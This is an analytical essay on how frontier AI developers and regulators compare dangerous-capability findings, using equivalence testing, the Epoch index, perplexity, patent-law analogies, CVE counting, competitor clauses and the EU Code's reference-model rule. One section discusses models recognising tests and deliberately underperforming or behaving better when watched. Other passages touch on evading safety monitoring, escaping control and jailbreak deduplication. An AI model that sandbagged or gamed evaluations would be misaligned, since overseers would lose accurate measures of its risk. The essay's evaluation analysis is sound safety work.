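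Other evidence suggests that the newer Mythos Preview was better at this kind of task. AISI reports that it also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Equivalence testing

To show that two results are equivalent, the tester has to start by assuming that they differ. In equivalence testing, the tester sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then calculates a confidence interval for the actual difference. The tester can declare the results equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. For the usual 5% error rate, the tester uses a 90% interval. Drug regulators commonly test generic medicines this way, requiring the interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's to fall between 80% and 125%.

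If the margin is 10 percentage points either way, the later results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview show neither a difference nor equivalence, because the interval for the difference runs from −6 to +57 points. Ten attempts per model were too few. Even if both models had completed 5 of 10, the interval would have run from −33 to +33 points, which is too wide to show equivalence.

If both models' true success rate is 50%, the tester would need about 430 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 10 percentage points of each other. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that is up to 43 billion tokens per model. Widening the margin to 20 points reduces this to about 110 attempts per model, but a completion rate of 40% could then pass as equivalent to one of 55%.

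The margin has to depend on how much harm the hazard could do. If a group made ten attempts a year and the completion rate translated directly into real attacks, a margin of 10 percentage points would allow one extra successful attack a year. Some companies might accept that for ransomware attacks on small firms, but no one should accept it for biological weapons. As with the pH in *Warner-Jenkinson*, measuring a difference doesn't settle whether it is substantial. The tester also has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterward will tend to be just wide enough to cover the difference found.

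Counting the steps a model completed gives more information about each attempt than recording only whether it finished. Anterola and colleagues list an average of about 22 steps for both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. But models with the same average can pose different dangers. A model that always stopped at step 22 of a 32-step attack would never complete it, while a model that finished all 32 steps in six of ten attempts and stopped at step 7 in the other four would also average 22.

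### A lower bound that adds nothing

The proposed cyber floor has its own statistical problem. Under it, a model triggers stronger safeguards when the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero. The decision still depends on "a single noisy draw", which Anterola and colleagues chose this rule to avoid.

The lower end of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the completion rate at which the model would have only a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well as it did. For one completion in ten attempts, this means solving

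1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 0.0025. One completion in a thousand attempts gives about 0.000025, which is still above zero. It always will be, because a model whose true rate is zero can't succeed even once. With no completions, the lower end is exactly zero. So the rule is the same as "at least one completion", and the interval adds nothing.

That simpler rule is defensible. A real completion proves that the model can do the whole attack, though testers should check that it didn't exploit a fault in the simulation. Results are less certain for models that don't trigger the rule. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. With a hundred attempts, its chance of failing them all falls below 1%. The number of attempts therefore determines how capable a model can be without triggering the rule.

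Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate as below 5% in their table because the model failed all ten attempts. Ten failures are compatible with any rate up to 31%, the upper end of the same kind of interval. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, a tester would need 59 attempts with no completions.

The rule could instead require the lower bound to exceed some positive rate. At 5%, a model would need 3 completions in 10 attempts, so GPT-5.5 would have triggered the safeguards on its later result but not its earlier one. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because they would have to justify any other number. But they have to justify the number of attempts anyway, since it also affects how easily a model triggers the safeguards.

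### Putting different tests on one scale

Often two models have no tests in common, but an analyst can use other models to connect the tests they did take. If one group of models took tests A and B and another took B and C, the scores on B help to place all three tests and both groups on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index works this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores there would have been if every model had taken every test.

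The index borrows a formula from educational testing, where students may sit exams of different difficulty:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In the formula, C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, it predicts a score of 50%. The slope, α, controls how fast the score rises as ability passes difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores.

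Analysts can't compare raw score gaps across tests because tests have different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement in ability produces a gain more than twice as large on ARC-AGI. Near the top of a test, a real difference in ability could look like a tie. By the same formula, models at 165 and 175 should score 98.4% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI.

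The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty, for example, would leave all the predictions unchanged. The research group Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 therefore means "level with GPT-5" and doesn't correspond to any particular danger. The current version also gives each model a 90% interval. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that the new method has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The analyst still needs a margin to establish equivalence here, because overlapping intervals aren't enough.

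### Equal totals, unequal skills

The index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. This is its most important assumption for comparing hazards. Ho and colleagues state plainly that it isn't true, but adopt it for simplicity.

Suppose an index has only two tests, one of network attacks and one of biology, each with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1. Model P has an ability of 150 in both fields and scores 50% on each test. Model Q has an ability of 165 in network attacks and 135 in biology, so it scores 82% and 18%. Both models average 50%, and the index places both at 150. A company that treated them as interchangeable would miss that Q is much better at network attacks.

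Real models show milder versions of this. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those predicted from its index value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat these differences as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills. Coding is closer to cyberattack than reading images is, so models with the same index value could pose different cyber risks.

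An index limited to cybersecurity would have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a less clear advantage in finding vulnerabilities. Those skills help at different stages of an attack, so averaging them would hide the stage where the model helps most.

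To match a finding to a threshold, the assessor needs separate results for the skills the threshold describes. An overall index is still useful for deciding which models to test first, and a large jump in the index is a good reason to look for new dangers.

### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, without using benchmarks. Labs could agree on limits and not cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

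The calculation takes a text the model hasn't seen and looks at the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With N tokens, the average loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and a loss, or log-perplexity, of about 0.69. If the probability is only a quarter, the perplexity is 4 and the loss about 1.39. Lower is better.

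According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The curve runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) notes that OpenAI measured the curve on held-out code.

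Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, which teaches it to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which trains it to solve problems and write code.

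*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The losses come from OpenAI's curve, and the scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but if Anthropic's scale matches Epoch AI's, the formula predicts that GPT-4o would score about 2% on ARC-AGI and o3 about 68%. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern. Their losses are nearly identical, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

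Loss is still informative despite these figures. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is one of the main OpenAI models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, and of the two, the one with the lower loss has the higher score. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities but no ceiling. A low loss is therefore a reason to suspect that a model can do more than its tests have shown, but a high loss is a poor reason to conclude that it lacks dangerous capabilities.

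Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much improvement loss misses. It covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their index scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year for the leading open-weight models overall (the 95% interval for that ratio is 35% to 75%). The result may not apply to the largest companies' closed models, especially if a cap pushed those companies to put more effort into later training.

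Comparing losses between companies is harder still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores vary with the dataset and with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Faisal reports that Kaplan accepts comparisons between the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. These problems can be partly fixed. Ivanov adjusted for tokenizers and found that the choice between code, web text and other material made little difference to the main result. But a company could raise its model's perplexity on purpose. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

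According to Faisal, Kaplan would instead rely on a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch index. Labs would also test whether their models can evade safety monitoring and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the labs would check the results. This approach would detect the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but not the one between P and Q. To detect that difference, the auditors would also need to see the separate skills.

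### When a model recognises the test

Models can also behave differently because they recognise that someone is testing them. Current models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. Recognising a test is different from having seen its problems in training, which was OpenAI's worry about Astra and ExploitBench. A model that has memorised the answers scores too high, while one that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly. In tests of conduct, such as whether a model misuses a password it finds, a model that recognises the test is likely to behave better than it would in ordinary use.

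Recognition does most damage to a comparison when one model does it more than the other. Suppose two models would each complete an attack 60% of the time in ordinary use but only 20% of the time when they suspect a test. If the older one suspects a test in 10% of attempts, its measured rate is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 60% = 56%

If the newer model suspects a test in 90% of attempts, the same calculation gives 24%. A company might conclude that the newer model is much less dangerous, although the two models are equally capable. Running more attempts would only make the misleading 24% more precise.

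Testers can compare attempts in which the model mentioned being tested with those in which it didn't. This check is partial, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the tasks that arouse suspicion may also be harder. More realistic simulations also help. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond, though mainly to see how models cope with better-protected networks. Testers can also train a copy of the model on a few correct solutions. If the copy's score rises far more than so little training should explain, the original was probably performing below its ability, and its score shouldn't count as evidence that it is less capable than another model.

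## Deciding whether a finding is new or already known

Once testers trust a result, the company has to decide whether it needs new analysis. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". If the company has already dealt with the risk, it can stop there. Patent examiners face a similar question with every application. They use a strict test to decide whether an invention is already known and a looser one to decide whether it only rearranges known things.

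### One earlier report with every element

An invention isn't new if a single earlier disclosure contains every element of the patent claim and tells skilled readers enough to make it. A book that shows a stool with a seat and three legs doesn't defeat a claim to a folding stool. Adding a catalogue of folding joints doesn't change that, because the examiner can't combine two sources under this test. But the claim fails if the book shows the complete folding stool under another name, such as "portable perch".

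The same procedure works for a finding that renames a known capability. Suppose a company reported in January that its model could find unknown flaws in a web browser and write working attack code, with an expert choosing where to look. In June it reports that a new model produces "automated proof of vulnerability". The assessor lists what the June finding involves: unknown flaws, working code, the kind of target and the human help needed. If the January report covers all of these, the June finding is already known. But if the new model works without the expert, the finding is new, because the January report did not cover that.

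The single-source rule is useful here too. If a company has one report on finding flaws and another on exploiting them, and neither covers a model that does both, the company shouldn't be able to combine them afterwards and say it had already assessed the combined ability. A test score alone is also a weak earlier disclosure, because it doesn't show who could use the ability or what they could do with it.

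### Abilities that nobody noticed

A disclosure can contain an element without mentioning it. In *Schering v. Geneva* (2003), Schering's first patent covered loratadine, the allergy drug sold as Claritin. As that patent neared expiry and other companies prepared to sell the drug, Schering relied on a second patent, for a chemical that the body makes from loratadine. The first patent never mentioned this chemical, and nobody at the time had recognised that taking loratadine produced it. The Federal Circuit still held the disputed claims invalid, because anyone who took loratadine as the first patent described would inevitably produce the chemical.

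Lawyers call this inherent anticipation, and it requires more than a possibility that the chemical would appear. If the chemical had appeared only under conditions that the first patent didn't describe, that patent wouldn't have disclosed it.

AI models often turn out to have abilities that their first testers missed. Suppose a company releases a model in January, and in August a team uses newly written software to get it to complete a network attack. The model hasn't changed, but under the *Schering* standard the ability would count as inherent only if ordinary use of the model in January would inevitably have brought it out. An ability that depends on software written in August doesn't meet that standard. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a good reason not to assume an old report covers all of its abilities.

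Even an inherent ability should count as new when a company decides what to analyse. Patent law's inherency rule exists to stop anyone from taking away what the public already has. Without it, patients who took an old drug in the old way might have infringed Schering's new patent. Nobody loses anything comparable when a company writes another risk analysis, and the company can't have designed safeguards for an ability it didn't know about.

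Inherency is more useful for working out when the danger began. If the ability was present in January, the company should search its records for misuse since then and retest other models that might share the ability. A company may also argue that a new model adds no risk because its predecessor had the same ability without anyone noticing, which could be true, but the company would then need to assess both models.

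### Combinations of known parts

A new invention doesn't deserve a patent if it would have been obvious to a skilled person. To judge obviousness, the examiner may combine sources. *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) concerned an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor mounted at a fixed point. Adjustable pedals and electronic sensors already existed. The Federal Circuit had looked for a specific teaching or motivation that would have led an engineer to combine them as the patent did. The US Supreme Court found that approach too rigid and held the disputed claim obvious. It said that a combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious if it only produces predictable results. It also warned that showing each part to be old isn't enough, since nearly every invention uses old parts. There also has to be a reason a skilled person would have combined them.

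Many AI misuse findings are combinations of this kind. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned for ways into networks, harvested passwords, wrote malware, stole data and drafted ransom notes. Criminals had done each of these things before, and combining them was predictable, so an examiner would probably have called the combination obvious. But one unskilled person could now do work that used to take several skilled people.

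A finding can be obvious and still need to be reported. In the invented ransomware example, findings A and C crossed the threshold only in combination, and anyone who had both reports could have predicted that. The obviousness test is still useful for finding where the company's earlier work fell short. If a skilled analyst would have expected the combination, the company's risk model should already have included it, and the company should ask why nobody tested it. If even skilled analysts are surprised, the company needs to add a new pathway to its risk model.

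Jackson and colleagues argue that company thresholds focus too much on novel capabilities. Rare and spectacular attacks get attention, but ordinary techniques that AI makes cheaper may do more damage sooner. An assessor who sorts findings by novelty could make the same mistake.

Stelling and colleagues found that Meta was the only company in their study that had committed to look for new risks after deployment or to add newly discovered ones to its risk models. If someone found a surprising combination in a model released by one of the other companies, no commitment would require that company to revise its analysis.

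### Why "covered" and "known" need separate tests

For a long time, courts could use the same comparison to decide both infringement and novelty. In *Peters v. Active* (1889), the US Supreme Court stated that anything that would infringe a patent if it came later defeats the patent if it came earlier.

The maxim works when both comparisons use the literal words of the claim, but not when infringement rests on equivalence. The patent in *Warner-Jenkinson* covered filtering dye at a pH of about 6.0 to 9.0, and the jury found that a later process at a pH of 5.0 infringed as an equivalent. If someone had published that process years before the patent, the publication wouldn't have anticipated the claim, because it wouldn't have disclosed filtering at 6.0 to 9.0. It might have made the claim obvious, but obviousness is a separate test with its own evidence.

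American courts limit the maxim accordingly. Durham (2007), in *Patent Symmetry*, cites a Federal Circuit ruling that literal infringement mirrors anticipation, while infringement by equivalence is only "somewhat akin to obviousness". Similarly, under European Patent Office guidelines, examiners should not read an earlier document as including well-known equivalents that it doesn't disclose, because equivalents are a matter for obviousness.

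A few months after the UK Supreme Court widened the scope of infringement in *Actavis v Eli Lilly*, a High Court judge had to decide in *Generics v Yeda* (2017) whether the wider scope also applied to novelty. If it did, an earlier disclosure could defeat a patent by describing something merely equivalent to the invention. He held that an earlier disclosure defeats novelty only if it falls within the claim as normally interpreted, even though a later product can infringe without falling within it.

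Durham explains why the two comparisons are hard to merge. A court decides whether an invention is obvious by comparing it with everything previously known, as of one fixed date. It decides infringement by comparing a product with one patent, and the product may appear at any time during the patent's life. Durham proposes bringing the tests closer together but would keep some of the asymmetry. Holbrook (2009) adds in *Equivalency and Patent Law's Possession Paradox* that equivalence mainly protects inventors against technology that didn't exist when they applied. A patent can therefore cover things that no one could have learned to make from its text.

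Thresholds need the same separation, for a different reason. A wide test of coverage brings unforeseen techniques under existing safeguards. But if the company used the same wide test to decide what it already knew, it could skip analyzing an unforeseen technique because it had once assessed something equivalent. In the ransomware example, the company wouldn't have learned from a report on finding A, the software attack, that it should train its help-desk staff against finding B.

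| Finding | Covered by a threshold? | Already known? | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known ability under a new name | Yes | Yes | Keep the existing safeguards |
| A new technique that gives attackers the ability the threshold describes | Yes, by equivalence | No | Apply the safeguards and analyse the technique |
| A new danger that no threshold describes | No | No | Analyse it and consider a new threshold |
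| A familiar danger that no threshold describes | No | Yes | Explain why there is no threshold |

Assessors would do harm if they borrowed the patent rule that an owner can't use equivalence to claim something already public, which Holbrook lists among the limits on the doctrine of equivalents. The rule keeps old technology free for everyone to use. If assessors applied it to a threshold, the more widely known a dangerous technique was, the harder it would be to bring a model that performs it under the safeguards.

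### Counting flaws by what fixes them

Computer security has practical rules for duplicates. The CVE programme gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifying number, so people who describe it differently know they mean the same one. Authorised organisations assign the numbers and often have to decide whether a report describes one vulnerability or several.

The CVE Program once relied on the type of vulnerability to decide how many CVE numbers to assign. *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed asking instead whether the flaws could be fixed independently. Under this test, two flaws are separate if a programmer can fix one without fixing the other. The Program's later *CVE Counting Rules* made this the first question in the decision.

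Several products can also contain the same flaw. *The CVE program's new rules*, an account of version 4.0 by the security company Semgrep, quotes the rule that products that are vulnerable because they share the same faulty code must share one number, even if different companies sell them. The CVE Program has since updated its rules, and the latest version, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August.

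People miscount even when the rule is clear. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* lists three common causes: nobody researched how the pieces of code were related, two organisations assigned numbers without talking to each other, or someone made a mistake such as a typo. The first two are likely with AI findings too, because companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to tell whether two models share a weakness.

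Automatic sorting can make much larger errors. Klees, Ruef and colleagues tested it in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018). Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. One flaw can cause thousands of crashes, so researchers use software to group them and often report the number of groups as if it were the number of flaws. The team checked crashes from one program against its later repairs and counted two crashes as the same flaw if a single repair stopped both.

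A popular tool had labelled more than 57,000 of the crashes unique because each took a somewhat different path through the code, but nine repairs stopped them all. A second method, which compares the functions running at the moment of the crash, did better but still produced about 46 groups per flaw on average. It also mixed different flaws together: about 16% of the groups for one flaw contained crashes from another. In five cases, the only crash that revealed a flaw looked like a crash from a different one, so automatic sorting would have discarded it.

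These results come from one program. A single repair can sometimes fix two flaws, but that can't explain such a large overcount. A model's developer could easily report a similarly inflated count. If a company announces that its model found 500 vulnerabilities, that number means little until someone has matched the vulnerabilities to repairs. Other teams running similar models on the same software may also have found many of the same flaws.

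Counting repairs is similar to the earlier test of whether one safeguard stops both findings, but is often easier to check because programmers can try the repair. However, it counts flaws rather than hazards. Two flaws in the same browser might need separate repairs even though they let the same attacker do the same damage.

### When two AI reports describe the same problem

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm, has a category for near-duplicates, called variants. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes variants as cases that share the causes of a known incident, produce similar harm and involve the same AI systems. The editors list a variant under the first such incident instead of opening a new entry, and they accept it without the outside reporting they require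 for other incidents.

This definition is close to patent law's function-way-result test, but it also requires the system to be the same. If two companies' chatbots give the same dangerous advice for the same reason, the database can therefore list two incidents, while the CVE rule would assign one number if the fault lay in shared code. Two entries make sense for assigning responsibility, because both companies have to act, but one is better for counting hazards. An assessor could serve both purposes by giving the hazard one entry and listing each affected model under it.

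Listing variants together can also mislead readers who look only at the number of entries, because one incident with 300 variants may be a much bigger problem than ten incidents with none.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside researchers report AI flaws on a standard form. A coordination centre would then pass each report to every developer it may concern, because a flaw in one company's model often affects others. The centre would need a rule from the start for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw.

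Jailbreaks would be the hardest reports to sort. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a company receives 40 reports of jailbreaks in one model. If engineers repair one weakness and 30 of the jailbreaks stop working, those 30 were probably duplicates. If a second repair stops eight more and a third stops the last two, the 40 reports probably described three weaknesses.

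The count depends on how the engineers make the repairs. If they block only the exact wording of each reported jailbreak, they will need 40 repairs and count 40 flaws. If they make the model refuse every question about chemistry, they may stop all 40 at once without learning how many flaws there were. The company could set a standard before it starts, such as requiring each repair to also stop reworded versions of the same jailbreak without blocking ordinary requests.

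A jailbreak is also not a hazard in itself. One jailbreak might unlock both biological and cyber abilities, so it would belong under two hazards. In the example, all three weaknesses might give access to the same harmful ability. If so, a company could fix two of them and attackers might still be able to do nearly everything they could before by using the third.

### "Others already offer it"

A company may accept that a finding is real and dangerous but still argue that its model adds no risk, because people can already get the same help elsewhere. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six companies' frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly.

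Some companies have put the comparison into their thresholds. Amazon's cyber threshold requires material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which might include other models. Meta's first framework went further. A model reached its critical threshold only if the harmful scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This wording fails when two companies release equally dangerous models, because an attacker could use either one, so neither meets the threshold.

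Williams and colleagues compare this with a legal problem about asbestos. A worker was exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at that mine. Some courts still hold all the owners liable. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* avoids the worst of the problem by asking whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a harmful scenario, a test that two models can both meet.

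Other companies apply the comparison later, when they decide which safeguards a model needs or whether to go ahead.

| Company | When other models can count | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
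| Google DeepMind | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | It is one consideration among several in deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable |
| Anthropic | Industry-wide risk is high and the comparison helps to justify going ahead | Anthropic must publish further analysis, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role |

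According to Google DeepMind's version 3.1, the company's own release probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for a comparable provision in version 3.0. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their share of the total risk is small.

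It is better to compare a model with what is already available after deciding whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold measures the help a model gives relative to the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release in 2026 can't keep a finding below the threshold. The company has to admit that its model has crossed before it can argue that the crossing makes little difference. If the threshold itself takes availability into account, the record may show only that the model didn't cross, and readers can't tell whether the model is harmless or whether it is dangerous but has rivals that are dangerous too.

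#### How the baseline moves

Critics mainly object that this approach allows the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned of, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says that comparison with existing models "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk", and its contributors call it a "slippery slope", particularly for openly downloadable models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the second baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that this rise in risk may also go undetected.

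An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of completing some attack with 2023 tools, and companies accept any model that raises the chance by no more than a fifth over the best model already available. The first model raises it to 2.4%, which looks trivial. If nine more models each use the full allowance, the chance becomes

2% × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 12.4%

The tenth model raises the group's chance of success by only about 2 percentage points over the ninth, but the group is now six times as likely to succeed as in 2023. If companies had instead limited the total increase since 2023 to 3 points, the sixth model would have exceeded the limit.

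*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Doing so would slow the growth in this example. If each model could add only 0.4 percentage points, the chance after ten models would be 6%, but it would keep rising for as long as the baseline moved.

The number of developers can hide risk in a similar way. In the discussion under the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argues that with three to ten developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disagrees and imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then

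1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

With only two developers, the chance of a disaster would be 96%. So each of the three can truthfully say that its own work adds only 3.2 percentage points, even though a disaster is almost certain and each developer would be intolerably dangerous alone.

#### The case for allowing the comparison

The argument for these clauses is that safeguards take time and money, and may achieve little if an attacker can use another model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that a downloadable model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research on leading models.

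This is a reasonable reply when the help really is equivalent and available. To establish that, Williams and colleagues point out, a company would have to know that the other model has crossed the threshold and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards wouldn't raise the total risk. Companies find it hard to judge whether even their own models have crossed a threshold, and how strong their own safeguards are. They may know a competitor's model only from its published scores, and may not know about all its safeguards.

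The third depends on how attackers behave. They have to know about the other model and be able to switch to it easily. A criminal who has never heard of the more dangerous model might use the famous one instead. The two models also must not be more useful together than apart, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely. In the ransomware example, a rival's model that offers finding A does not justify releasing one that offers finding C.

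For some hazards, it hardly matters whether other models pose the same danger. If a model gives harmful health advice, the number of people harmed grows with the number of users, whatever other chatbots do. Other models matter even less when the hazard is that a model might act against its developer's wishes. If each of two such models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. The second model's developer can't say that the danger already existed, because its own model adds to it.

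A comparison that is correct at release can go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that users can later retrain a downloadable model in ways that weaken its safety protections, so a model that seemed only to match an existing capability may become more dangerous. The competitor might also add safeguards to its own model or withdraw it, and attackers could then no longer get the same help there. OpenAI's clause sets conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a competitor but none for raising them again.

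## Clearing a new model by comparison with one already assessed

In July 2026, the EU's AI Office told companies to use competitor clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Comparing a new model with one of the company's own is more routine. The company knows far more about its own models than about a competitor's, and the comparison can save weeks of testing. Under the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), a company may skip some of its usual duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model.

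The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. In September 2026 it still offered the original text of July 2025. The Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying rules since 2 August 2026. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance on its concepts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, covers who within a company is responsible for managing risk. Nothing similar seems to have appeared on the comparison rule, so companies have to rely on the Code's text alone.

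### What can serve as a reference

A company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The Code requires every signatory to consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A new model might therefore count as similarly safe for biological weapons and still need a full assessment for cyberattacks.

To be a safe reference model for one of these risks, a model has to meet three requirements:

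- It went on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report, the document that sets out the assessment.
- The company making the comparison knows enough about it. The Code presumes this for the company's own models, and for any other model if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
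- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The need for inside knowledge rules out most comparisons with competitors' models. This restriction is probably wise. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare between companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

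Under the exception for older models, some models can qualify as references even though nobody has assessed them under the Code. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the AI Act. Claude Opus 4, for example, could still qualify even though Anthropic treated it as having crossed CB-1. But a leading model of 2026 will outscore anything from early 2025, so these older models are mainly useful as references for clearing smaller, cheaper ones.

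### Three conditions and a safety margin

The company first has to identify the new model's risks. It can't use the comparison if it reasonably foresees a materially different way for the harm to happen. In the ransomware example, suppose the reference model helps only with the software attack, while the new model can also deceive the help desk. That is arguably a different scenario. If so, the company couldn't use the comparison, however low the new model's scores were.

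The company also compares the two models on lightweight benchmarks, some for general ability and some for the particular risk. The new model's scores must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", though the company may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.

The word "all" makes this condition strict. Suppose two models are equally capable, so each is equally likely to score higher on any given test. With ten independent tests, there is only about a 1 in 1,024 chance that the new model scores higher on none of them. Without some tolerance, almost no new model would pass, and a company could improve its chances by running fewer tests.

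Finally, the company must not know of any difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and must have no other reason to believe the risk is higher.

The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error and gaps in a company's knowledge, but gives no figure. The tolerance for negligible error lets a company pass a model that scored slightly higher than the reference, though the safety margin may require it to fail one that scored slightly lower. Suppose the reference scores 60, the new model scores 58, and the uncertainty in the difference is 5 points either way. The new model could then be between 7 points below the reference and 3 points above it. If the company has decided that only an increase of up to 2 points would be harmless, it can't yet clear the model. Statisticians call this non-inferiority testing,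 a one-sided form of equivalence testing. Only the upper end of the interval matters, because it isn't a problem if the new model is much less dangerous.

### Which duties the comparison removes

| Duty | What the company may skip |
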